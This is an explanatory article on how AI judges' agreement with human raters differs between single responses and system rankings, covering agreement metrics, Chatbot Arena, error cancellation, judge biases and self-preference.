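# Instance-level and system-level agreement in evaluating AI judges

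## What does it mean for an AI judge to agree with humans?

An AI judge is a language model or reward model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. A developer who wants to know whether a new chatbot writes better answers than the old one can pay people to read thousands of answers, which is slow and expensive, or use an AI judge. The judge can be a general-purpose language model prompted for a verdict, or a reward model, which is trained specifically to score a response to a prompt with a single number. Developers often use that number as the training signal for another model.

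Developers use AI judges to rank models on leaderboards, pick the best of several draft answers, train models and flag bad responses. In each case the judge's verdicts stand in for human ones, so researchers measure how well the two agree, at two levels. Instance-level agreement is how often, or how closely, judge and human verdicts match on single instances. An instance is either one response or a pair of responses to the same prompt. System-level agreement is how closely the judge's ranking of systems matches the human ranking. A system is the model or configuration that produced the responses. A judge can do well at either level and badly at the other.

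### From single verdicts to a leaderboard

In pointwise judging, the judge sees one response and scores it. In pairwise judging, it sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of 48 judges, prompted each language model in four ways. Three were pointwise and asked for a score from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", or a yes or no on whether the response was good, with the probability of "yes" as the score. The fourth was pairwise and asked for a preference between the response and one written by an early version of GPT-4.

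Pairwise judging requires many more verdicts as the number of systems grows. For *n* systems and *m* prompts, a pointwise judge needs *m* × *n* verdicts. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that a judge comparing every pair needs *m* × *n* × (*n* − 1), because each pair must be shown in both orders to offset any bias towards the first or second position. With 20 systems and 500 prompts, that is 190,000 verdicts instead of 10,000. Leaderboards often compare every system with one fixed opponent to reduce this number.

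The process for turning verdicts into a leaderboard is the same in either case. In the JuStRank study, Gera and colleagues ran every judge over the responses of 63 systems to 500 prompts, about 32,000 responses in all. This gave each judge a table of scores with a row for each prompt and a column for each system. An aggregation method then reduced each column to one number, and sorting these numbers produced the ranking.

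The simplest aggregation method is the mean score. The median often fails with language-model judges because their scores cluster on a few values, leaving many systems with the same median. Another option is the win rate, the share of comparisons a system wins against one or more other systems. Pointwise scores can be converted into a win rate by counting the higher-scoring response as the winner, but a win rate can't be converted back into pointwise scores because a record of wins doesn't include how good each response was.

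The Bradley–Terry model also starts from wins and losses, and it gives each system one strength score. If system A has strength *a* and system B has strength *b*, the model puts the probability that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

Equal strengths give A a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.85 raises it to about 70%. The fitted strengths are the ones that make the observed wins and losses most likely. The method is useful when systems have faced different opponents, because it gives more credit for beating a strong system than a weak one. When every system has answered the same prompts and ties are rare, it tends to rank them much as the plain win rate does. Gera and colleagues found that the aggregation method did not significantly affect how well judges matched the human ranking, but the choice of judge and the form of the verdict had large effects. Gao and colleagues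 add that the mean, the usual choice for pointwise scores, is not always the best.

All these methods keep a system's overall wins or score but discard which prompts they came from.

### How researchers measure agreement

Five measures cover most of the literature.

| Measure | Level | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, or percent agreement | Instance | 85% means that judge and human gave the same verdict on 85 of 100 instances |
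| Cohen's κ | Instance | 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and below 0 is worse than chance |
| Correlation of scores (Pearson's r) | Instance | Near 1 means that the judge's scores rise and fall in step with the human scores |
| Kendall's τ | System | 0.8 means that, without ties, the two rankings put 90% of system pairs in the same order |
| Spearman's ρ | System | Near 1 means that nearly every system has about the same rank in both rankings |

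An agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing what random guessing would score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 compared pairs of answers, it matched human experts' votes 66% of the time with ties included and 85% with ties left out. A random judge would have scored 33% with ties and 50% without them.

Cohen's κ corrects for chance agreement. It equals (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed share of matches and *c* is the share expected if both raters kept their usual mix of verdicts but assigned them independently of each other. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, six people each checked 30 responses for a violation of a rubric. The AI judge matched them on 86.7% of the labels, with a κ of 0.71, so chance alone would have produced a match a little more than half the time.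 Pairs of humans matched each other on 88.9%, with a κ of 0.76. It makes sense to compare the judge with this human figure because people disagree too, and *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that they disagree much more on some items than on others.

Correlation is a looser test of agreement than κ. A judge that scores every response exactly one point below the human score correlates perfectly with the humans but never gives the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore applies both tests in turn. Of 54 judges, 36 had a correlation with human scores of at least 0.80, and only 27 of those also had a κ in the range of human raters.

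At the system level, if there are no ties, Kendall's τ is the share of system pairs that humans and the judge rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Spearman's ρ is based on the squared difference between each system's two ranks. Suppose humans rank five systems and a judge swaps the top two. One pair in ten is reversed, so τ is 0.8, and ρ is 0.9. If the judge instead moves the best system to last place and leaves the others in order, τ falls to 0.2 and ρ to 0. Gao and colleagues note that ρ is more widely used, and readers comparing studies should check which one each reports.

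The two levels also need different data. Instance-level agreement requires human verdicts on the same responses that the judge saw. System-level agreement requires only two rankings of the same systems, which can come from different prompts. In the JuStRank study, the judges scored answers to the 500 prompts, while the human ranking came from about 300,000 votes on a separate set of similar prompts. The public record of those votes does not contain the prompts or the responses. A study of this kind can therefore find a high τ without checking any single verdict against a human one.

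When humans and AI judges rate the same responses, researchers can compute both instance-level and system-level agreement from those ratings. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) does this for 300 samples of model behaviour. On individual samples, the correlation between human and judge ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Agreement was substantially higher when the ratings were averaged for each of the 25 models.

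### Chatbot Arena as the human reference

The human ranking in these studies usually comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*, so a model's reputation should not help it.

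Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the platform's methods, that the site asks for comparisons because a consistent grading rubric is hard to set across so many people, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. The platform estimates each AI model's strength by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, then rescales the estimates to resemble chess ratings. It had about 240,000 votes in January 2024. By mid-2026 it had more than 82 million, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*.

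Arena covers more systems than any other public source of human verdicts, and developers advertise how well their automatic leaderboards reproduce its ranking. Gao and colleagues report that AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, two leaderboards that replace human voters with an AI judge, reach a Spearman's ρ of around 0.95 with Arena's ranking.

Still, Arena's ranking reflects its voters' tastes. Chiang and colleagues expected those voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and their study measured helpfulness but not safety. When they asked two graduate students to fact-check a sample of votes, one student preferred GPT-4-Turbo to GPT-3.5-Turbo in 89.4% of cases, while the site's users preferred it in 76.3%. A judge that agreed perfectly with the users would therefore sometimes disagree with that student.

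### Ten prompts, one win rate

An AI judge can agree with humans about which system is better while disagreeing with them on most individual prompts. Suppose systems A and B each answer ten prompts. Humans prefer A's answer on prompts 1 to 7, and the judge prefers A's answer on prompts 4 to 10. Both prefer A on seven of the ten prompts, but they agree with each other only on prompts 4 to 7.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
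|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans prefer | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | B |
| Judge prefers | B | B | B | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Same verdict? | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The judge and the humans both give A a win rate of 70% and rank it first, so they agree perfectly at the system level. On single prompts, the judge matches the humans only four times in ten. Two raters who each chose A 70% of the time, independently of each other, would match on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of prompts, so κ is (0.40 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about −0.43. No judge that gives A seven wins out of ten could match these humans less often. The rankings still match because the judge's three errors against A and three errors in its favour offset each other in the total.

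Conversely, a judge can agree with humans on most prompts and still rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose humans prefer system A to system B on six prompts out of ten, and the judge agrees with them on eight but wrongly picks B on the other two. Its accuracy is 80% and its κ is about 0.62, which are respectable scores. But the judge gives A four wins instead of six, so it ranks B first.

A milder version of the first case occurs with real votes. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge a sample of Arena comparisons in which GPT-4-Turbo faced a weaker model. Against Llama-2-13B, GPT-4-Turbo's win rate was 81.2% with the site's users and 78.8% with the judge. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 76.3% and 79.4%. In each set, the judge matched the users' individual votes only 75.6% of the time, even though the win rates alone would make it look like a good substitute for them. Much of that agreement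 could be due to chance, because two raters who both favour GPT-4-Turbo about four times in five will often agree regardless of what the answers contain. If every vote were a plain win or loss, κ would be about 0.24 in the Llama set and 0.29 in the other.

### Average quality, the better answer and the acceptable answer

Which level matters depends on what the judge is used for. A leaderboard ranks systems by their average quality, so τ or ρ between the judge's ranking and a human ranking is the relevant measure. If a program generates two answers and uses the judge to choose which one to show the user, its designers need to know how accurate the judge is on pairs of responses to the same prompt, which they can't learn from a ranking of systems.

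A company that screens a chatbot's replies asks a third question, which is whether a given response is acceptable. Answering it takes a standard for acceptability as well as a ranking, because the better of two dangerous responses is still dangerous. Researchers can treat the judge as a classifier, as *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes, and compute its precision (the share of flagged responses that humans would also flag) and its recall (the share of responses humans would flag that the judge catches). Each of the three questions needs its own test, because passing one is weak evidence about the others.

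Human voters can become harder to satisfy without changing which model they prefer. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models an Arena voter as someone who picks a winner by comparing the perceived quality of two answers, but votes "both are bad" when even the better one falls below a minimum standard. The paper follows 1.26 million votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change in that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, even though voters could not see which models they were judging. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, when most of the voting took place. An AI judge that exactly copied the voters of 2023 would probably still have picked the right winners a year later, but it would have passed answers that people had begun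 to reject.

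## Why can a judge that is often wrong about single answers still rank models correctly?

In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), a study of mathematical reasoning, AI judges often exceeded 80% accuracy on single cases. Nearly one verdict in five can still be wrong at that accuracy, yet the judges consistently ranked models by how well they did the tasks. In the ten-prompt example, the ranking stayed correct because the judge's errors happened to cancel out. With enough prompts, a correct ranking doesn't depend on luck, as long as the judge is no more likely to err against one system than against another.

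### How judge errors shrink a win rate

Suppose systems A and B answer the same prompts, and the better answer to each prompt is the one most people would prefer. A's answer is better on a share *p* of the prompts, and B's is better on the rest. The judge picks the better answer with probability *a*, whichever system wrote it.

The judge then picks A in two situations. Either A's answer is better and the judge is right, which happens on a share *p* × *a* of the prompts, or B's answer is better and the judge is wrong, which happens on a share (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*). Adding the two and rearranging gives

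judged win rate of A = 1/2 + (2*a* − 1)(*p* − 1/2).

The term *p* − 1/2 is A's true lead over an even split, and the judge's errors multiply it by 2*a* − 1. This factor is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin flip. For a judge that is right 65% of the time it is 0.3, so a true win rate of 60% becomes a judged win rate of 53%, and A still ranks first. This judge looks poor on single prompts, where its κ is only about 0.29, but the expected order is right for any accuracy above one half.

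Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, derived the same factor for a different problem, which was comparing the accuracy of two programs that sort items into two classes when the answer labels are sometimes wrong. If each label is right with probability *q*, independently of the programs' errors, the expected gap between the programs' measured accuracies is 2*q* − 1 times the true gap.

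The smaller lead is harder to tell from chance. The standard deviation of the judged win rate is about 2.2 percentage points with 500 prompts and about 1.1 with 2,000. The table shows how often the 65% judge and a perfect judge would each put A first.

| A's true win rate | Expected judged win rate | Right order, 500 prompts | Right order, 2,000 prompts | Perfect judge, 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
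| 60% | 53% | 91% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 52% | 50.6% | 61% | 70% | 81% |

Even the perfect judge would rank the closer pair in the wrong order about one time in five, because 500 prompts are a small sample for a lead of two points. The number of prompts needed for a given level of confidence grows roughly with 1 / (2*a* − 1)², so the 65% judge needs about eleven times as many as a perfect one. When A's true win rate is 52%, being 95% sure of the right order takes about 1,700 prompts with a perfect judge and about 19,000 with the 65% judge.

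A developer could instead ask for several verdicts on each prompt and take the majority. If three independent verdicts are each right 65% of the time, their majority is right about 72% of the time, which makes the expected lead about 1.5 times larger. Spending the same money on three times as many prompts leaves the expected lead unchanged but shrinks the random scatter by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, so it is the better use of the money. Dorner and Hardt prove that with a large enough budget, one label per item beats a majority of several. The exceptions include labels that favour the worse program and items that are expensive to collect.

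Repeated verdicts from one AI judge add little information because they aren't independent. If the judge makes the same mistake each time, a majority vote won't correct it. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges assess 500 comparisons three times each. The judges gave the same verdict all three times on 81% to 100% of the comparisons, depending on the judge.

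The arithmetic also applies when a judge marks single responses "correct" or "incorrect", though it may make one kind of error more often than the other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. This judge would score a system that is right 50% of the time at 60%, and one that is right 60% of the time at 66%. Both scores are too high, but the better system still ranks first.

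*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the judged rate as a straight-line function of the true rate. The slope is the share of correct answers the judge accepts plus the share of incorrect answers it rejects, minus one, which is 0.6 in this example. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls this slope Youden's J, its usual name in medical testing, and notes that the same equation holds for win rates. When the judge is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, J equals 2*a* − 1, where *a* is that accuracy.

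### Noisy human votes lower the measured agreement

Researchers usually estimate a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with human votes, but one person's vote is an imperfect guide to what most people prefer. Suppose a voter picks the generally preferred answer 75% of the time, a judge does so 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 60% of prompts and both are wrong on 5%, so they match on only 65%. A perfect judge would match this voter on 75%.

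The same noise affects a ranking much less. If A's true win rate is 60%, these voters would give it 55% and the judge would give it 56%, so both would still rank A first. Noise in the votes can also make a judge's measured accuracy much lower than its true accuracy, and the judge's verdicts can be more informative than the votes used to check them.

Han and Kim found signs of this in real votes. They tested five judges on 4,000 Arena comparisons between nine systems. Each comparison had one human vote. The judges' agreement with these votes was low, with κ between 0.05 and 0.30. But two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reached a τ of 0.89 with the human ranking, placing only two of 36 system pairs in the wrong order. The other three had a τ of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.17, so a judge with a low κ can still rank systems well, though not every such judge does.

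Han and Kim also measured how many verdicts it took to reliably recover the human order of two systems, using 23 pairs in which the human vote had a clear winner. For each of the two best judges, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 of the pairs, whereas it took at least 50 human votes on eight pairs. On most pairs, a single verdict from either judge predicted the overall human preference at least as well as a single human vote.

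Some of the apparent judge error is probably noise in the human votes, but it is hard to say how much. Three of the judges all disagreed with the human vote on 15.8% of comparisons, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voter may have made an unusual choice. Across the 23 clear pairs, where noise in single votes largely averages out, all three judges were wrong about only one pair, which suggests noisy votes.

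Human averages can be noisy too. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, describe a translation competition in which the first human evaluation disagreed with most automatic metrics about which of two systems was better. A second human evaluation supported the metrics. Their explanation is that human averages are unbiased but vary a lot from sample to sample, whereas a metric may be biased but varies little. They estimate that a method that always named the better system would still appear wrong on about 5% of system pairs, because the human averages used to check it are noisy.

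### Averaging scores over many prompts

Scores behave much like wins and losses. The score a judge gives to one system's response to one prompt can be written as a sum:

score = overall average + system effect + prompt effect + remainder.

The system effect is how far a system's scores lie above or below average across all prompts. The prompt effect is how much higher or lower every system scores on a particular prompt, perhaps because it is easy or hard. The remainder is everything else, including the interaction between system and prompt (a system may be good overall but bad at limericks), luck in the particular answer, and errors by the judge.

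When a leaderboard averages a system's scores over *K* prompts, the system effect stays the same size. The remainders are as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel, and the variance of their average is the variance of a single remainder divided by *K*. Reliability is the share of the differences between system averages that comes from real system effects:

reliability = V(system) / (V(system) + V(remainder) / *K*).

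V stands for variance. Suppose that systems account for 5% of the variance in scores and the remainder accounts for the other 95%. For now, we assume that prompts have no effect.

| Prompts per system (*K*) | Reliability | Correlation between average score and true system effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The last column is the square root of the reliability. Human averages contain noise as well, so the expected correlation between judge and human averages is

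r(*K*) = r(∞) × √(judge reliability × human reliability),

where r(∞) is the correlation they would reach with unlimited prompts, and the judge's remainders are unrelated to the human ones. If both sets of scores follow the table and r(∞) is 1, the correlation rises from 0.05 with one prompt to 0.96 with 500. The judge is no better at scoring single responses at the end than it was at the start.

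Differences between systems can realistically account for only 5% of the variance in judges' scores. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), nine judges scored the responses of 42 systems from 0 to 5. Differences between systems accounted for 4.1% to 4.5% of the variance on MT-Bench (80 questions) and AlpacaEval 2, and 19.2% on a small sample of Arena Hard prompts. The share also depends on which systems a study includes, since a mix of old and new models produces larger differences than a group of recent ones.

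Scores can depend much more on the prompt than on the system that answers it. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined four responses to each of 5,000 Arena prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. These differences don't distort a ranking if every system answers the same prompts, because a hard prompt then lowers every system's average equally.

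Suppose that prompts account for 75% of the variance in scores, systems for 5% and the remainder for 20%. If every system answers the same prompts, only the remainder adds noise to the ranking, and 100 prompts give a reliability of 0.96. If each system answered its own random set of prompts, differences in difficulty would add noise too, and reaching the same reliability would take almost 500 prompts per system.

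Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two students who score 50% and 60%. The gap means more if they sat the same exam than if one of them sat last year's, which may have been easier. Wang's data come from benchmarks with right and wrong answers, not from AI judges, but the same statistics apply. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores that they attempted the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points. Also averaging over many attempts at each problem, which removes the luck in single answers, lowers it to 2–4 points.

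These calculations belong to generalizability theory, a branch of statistics developed for educational testing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to language-model ratings, distinguishes relative error from absolute error. Relative error changes the order of the things being rated, while absolute error also includes shifts that raise or lower every score together. Those shifts don't affect a ranking, so a leaderboard only needs the relative error to be small.

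### Robinson's ecological correlations

Social scientists found this gap between averages and individuals long before AI judges existed. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used the 1930 United States census to compare correlations across individuals with correlations across regions, which he called ecological correlations. Among people aged ten and over, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. The correlation between the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the nine larger census divisions.

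A correlation can even change sign between individuals and groups. Immigrants were somewhat more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country (correlation 0.118), but divisions with more immigrants had less illiteracy (correlation −0.619). Both can be true because immigrants were more likely to live in divisions where illiteracy was low overall.

Robinson explains that a region's percentages depend only on totals, such as how many residents are immigrants and how many can't read. Many populations have the same totals but differ in how many immigrants can't read, just as the judge and the humans in the ten-prompt example gave A the same win rate but preferred it on different sets of prompts. Robinson concludes that researchers can't substitute ecological correlations for individual ones.

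Robinson also gives a formula that links the two kinds of correlation. To apply it to AI judges, replace people with responses and regions with systems. If systems account for 5% of the variance in both the judge's scores and the human scores, the formula can be rearranged as

instance-level correlation = 0.05 × system-level correlation + 0.95 × within-system correlation.

The within-system correlation measures how closely judge and human scores rise and fall together across one system's responses. Suppose it is 0.30 for each of two judges. The first judge's system averages have a correlation of 0.95 with the human averages, and its instance-level correlation is 0.33. The second judge ranks the systems almost backwards, with a system-level correlation of −0.95, but its instance-level correlation is still 0.24. Someone who saw only the instance-level correlations would have little reason to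 suspect that the first judge produces a good leaderboard and the second a terrible one.

### When averaging works

Averaging only removes errors that are unrelated to which system wrote the response, but these errors can follow a pattern. In a pairwise experiment by Anand, for example, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. Showing every pair in both orders offsets this strong bias.

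An error that raises every system's score by the same amount also leaves the ranking unchanged, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) point out in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. They prove that, with enough data, the ranking is correct if the bias in each system's score is less than half the smallest gap between any two systems. High agreement on instances does not guarantee a bias that small. A judge that is right about 90% of a system's responses can still misstate that system's score by 10 percentage points if all its mistakes are in the same direction.

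A judge's bias toward one system adds to that system's measured effect, so it does not shrink as *K* grows. Anand assessed the impact of this bias by estimating how well one judge's system scores would generalize to other judges. On MT-Bench, the estimated reliability of a single judge could not exceed 0.60, even with unlimited prompts. The nine judges included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, and the limit rose to 0.80 with only the six current models. When judges chose between two answers instead of giving scores, the limit rose to 0.99, although that experiment covered only 11 systems.

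Human raters also differ in which systems they favour. On a set of machine-written summaries, Anand measured the ratio of this disagreement to the real differences between systems. It was 0.07 to 0.13 for AI judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. But judges that agree with each other can still be wrong. On the same summaries, moving from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, while agreement with the experts' ranking (τ) rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

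A judge also needs enough prompts to rank models correctly. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that on leaderboards that use an AI judge, between a fifth and three-quarters of neighbouring pairs of models were statistically indistinguishable. Most of this uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts. Variation in the judge's verdicts between runs made at most one more pair indistinguishable.

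Finally, the systems have to differ in quality. If differences between systems account for 0.5% of the variance in scores instead of 5%, 500 prompts give a reliability of about 0.72 instead of 0.96. If the systems are equally good, the ranking is noise, no matter how many prompts the judge scores.

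## When do a judge's errors fail to cancel, and can they be corrected?

Suppose system A gives the better answer on 55% of prompts and system B on the other 45%. One judge picks the better answer 90% of the time, but all its errors fall on prompts where A is better. It gives A 45% of the wins and ranks B first. A second judge is right only 65% of the time, but its errors are random. It gives A 51.5% of the wins and ranks A first.

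As the number of prompts grows, the second judge ranks the systems correctly more often, while the first gets the order wrong more often. The table shows how often each judge would put A first.

| Prompts | 90% judge, errors only against A | 65% judge, random errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 62% |
| 500 | 1% | 75% |
| 2,000 | under 0.1% | 91% |

The judged win rate depends on how the errors split between the two systems:

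judged win rate of A = true win rate of A − errors against A + errors in A's favour,

with both kinds of error counted as shares of all prompts. For the first judge this is 55 − 10 + 0 = 45. The second judge makes many more errors, but 19.25 points of them go against A and 15.75 points go in its favour, so A loses only 3.5 points. The order stays correct as long as the net loss is smaller than A's lead over an even split, which is five points here.

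A judge's accuracy limits its total number of errors but not how many of them raise a score and how many lower it. If a judge scores each system separately and matches the human verdict on a share *r* of each system's responses, one system's score can be too low by 1 − *r* and another's too high by the same amount. Dorner and colleagues conclude that agreement alone guarantees the right order only when the true scores differ by more than 2(1 − *r*). Leading models often differ by only a few percentage points. To guarantee the right order for a gap of two points, the judge would have to match humans on more than 99% of each system's responses.

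### How errors come to favour one system

A judge can rank systems in exactly the wrong order if they are all better than the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove this for a judge that answers the same questions as the systems and marks an answer correct when it matches its own. Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions, the judge gets 80 right, system A gets 95 and system B gets 85, and both systems get every question right that the judge does. Both systems match the judge on those 80 questions. On the other 20 the judge is wrong, so a system can match it only by being wrong too. A is wrong on five of them and B on 15, so the judge gives A a score of 85 and B a score of 95.

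Real systems get some questions wrong that the judge gets right, so the effect is usually milder. Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B to judge the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which Llama-3 70B itself scores 79%. Its ranking was badly scrambled, though not a full reversal of the true one.

With open-ended answers, a judge can favour a system's style without recognising the system. A judge that prefers bullet points and headings will favour every system that uses a lot of them. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five judges and found that style was their largest bias, with scores from 0.10 to 0.76. Most of it was a preference for formatted text over plain prose. Position bias was at most 0.04. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral, so a wordy system would gain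 from some of these judges and lose from another.

Style bias is harder to offset than position bias because a system's style stays the same whichever order the judge sees the answers in. Soumik tried nine ways of reducing the biases, and the best raised agreement with humans by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were not statistically significant. No judge reached more than 71% agreement, which leaves many errors that could favour particular systems.

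### JuStRank's measures of bias and decisiveness

JuStRank tested eight reward models and ten language models as judges, with four prompts for each language model. Gera and colleagues compared the judges' rankings with Arena's ranking for difficult English prompts. The table shows six of the ten best judge models, each with its best combination of verdict and aggregation method.

| Judge | Form of verdict | Kendall's τ |
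|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | One of five labels | 0.83 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Reward model score | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | Comparison with a fixed opponent | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Score from 0 to 100 | 0.81 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model score | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Probability of "yes" | 0.78 |

These figures are slightly inflated because Gera and colleagues picked each model's best combination after seeing the results. Still, some reward models with 8 billion parameters ranked systems as well as a language model about fifty times larger, even though developers train reward models to choose between individual responses.

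The language models here, except GPT-4o, usually did better when they gave a score or a label than when they made a comparison. Researchers often recommend comparisons over scores.

Gera and colleagues also compared their results with RewardBench, which tests how often a judge picks the better of two responses. The judges that did best on RewardBench were not always the best at ranking systems. The comparison doesn't isolate the difference between instance-level and system-level judging, because the prompts for the language-model judges differed slightly between the tests. Developers try to do well on RewardBench, so some newer reward models may also be overfitted to it.

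Gera and colleagues compared the judges' win rates with human ones for 968 pairs of systems and found that some judges exaggerated the human preference. When people preferred one system about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues call this decisiveness and measure it by fitting a curve that converts human win rates into the judge's. The curve is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution whose two parameters both equal α. When α is 1, the judge's win rates match the human ones on average. When α is 2, the curve is 3*x*² − 2*x*³, which turns a human win rate of 60% into 65% and one of 80% into 90%. An α below 1 means the judge is less decisive than the voters.

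Decisiveness can help a leaderboard because larger gaps take fewer prompts to detect. But some of a judge's apparent decisiveness may come from noise in the human votes it is compared with. If each voter picks the generally preferred answer 85% of the time, a true win rate of 93% appears as 80%, and a judge that reports 93% is less noisy than the voters. Alternatively, judges may use shortcuts to spot answers from strong systems. Gera and colleagues could not rule out either explanation, though the large differences between judges suggest shortcuts play a part.

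They measure a judge's bias towards a system as the judge's win rate for that system minus the human win rate, averaged over the system's opponents. A decisive judge would appear biased towards every strong system on this measure, so they first replace the human win rate with the judge win rate that the fitted curve predicts from it. Suppose α is 2 and humans prefer system A to system B 80% of the time, while the judge prefers it 95% of the time. The raw difference is 15 points, but the curve predicts 90%, so only about five points count as bias. The standard deviation of these biases across all systems, δ, measures the judge's tendency to treat systems unequally.

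Judges with a larger δ ranked systems worse (correlation with τ of −0.56), and more decisive judges ranked them better (0.55). The two traits were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), so a linear model using both would account for about 58% of the variation in τ between judges. Part of this relationship is built in, since δ and τ are both measured against the same human votes. A judge's accuracy on single pairs doesn't reveal either trait.

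Many of the judges had the same biases. Most of them strongly favoured Athene-70B, and often ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Some of this apparent bias may have come from the difference between the judges' prompts and the voters', since a system that was unusually good at the judges' prompts would look as if every judge favoured it.

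### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own answers. This would be a serious problem for leaderboards, because the best judges are often among the systems that developers want to rank. Gera and colleagues found some cases of self-preference, but the effect was not consistent across the four ways of prompting a model. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference in 20 models and found that more capable models were not reliably less prone to it.

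Self-preference is hard to separate from ordinary mistakes. When a question is too hard for a model, the model may answer wrongly and then miss the error when judging, but it might have accepted the same wrong answer from any other model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge's uncertainty on hard questions inflates measured self-preference, and that accounting for it could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. A fair test therefore has to compare how often a judge wrongly prefers its own answers with how often it wrongly prefers similar answers from other models.

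The bias can extend to related models. Developers often train a new model, called a student, on text written by an existing one. Li (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favour students related to them, and that this is harder to detect than other known biases. Leaderboard operators can exclude the judge's own model, but it is much harder to tell which other models were trained on the judge's text.

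The size of the effect seems to vary with the task. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different trained characters score the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or model family. Even a slight bias matters on a leaderboard if the systems are close. A bias of two percentage points towards a system with a true win rate of 49% would raise its measured win rate to 51% and reverse the ranking.

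### Do more judges help?

A panel of judges should do better than one if each judge has its own biases, but AI judges are not independent. The idea of using a panel goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, under which the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows, provided the voters are independent and each is right more often than not.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, they had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli then calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

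effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ),

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The formula gives *k* if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, it gives 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

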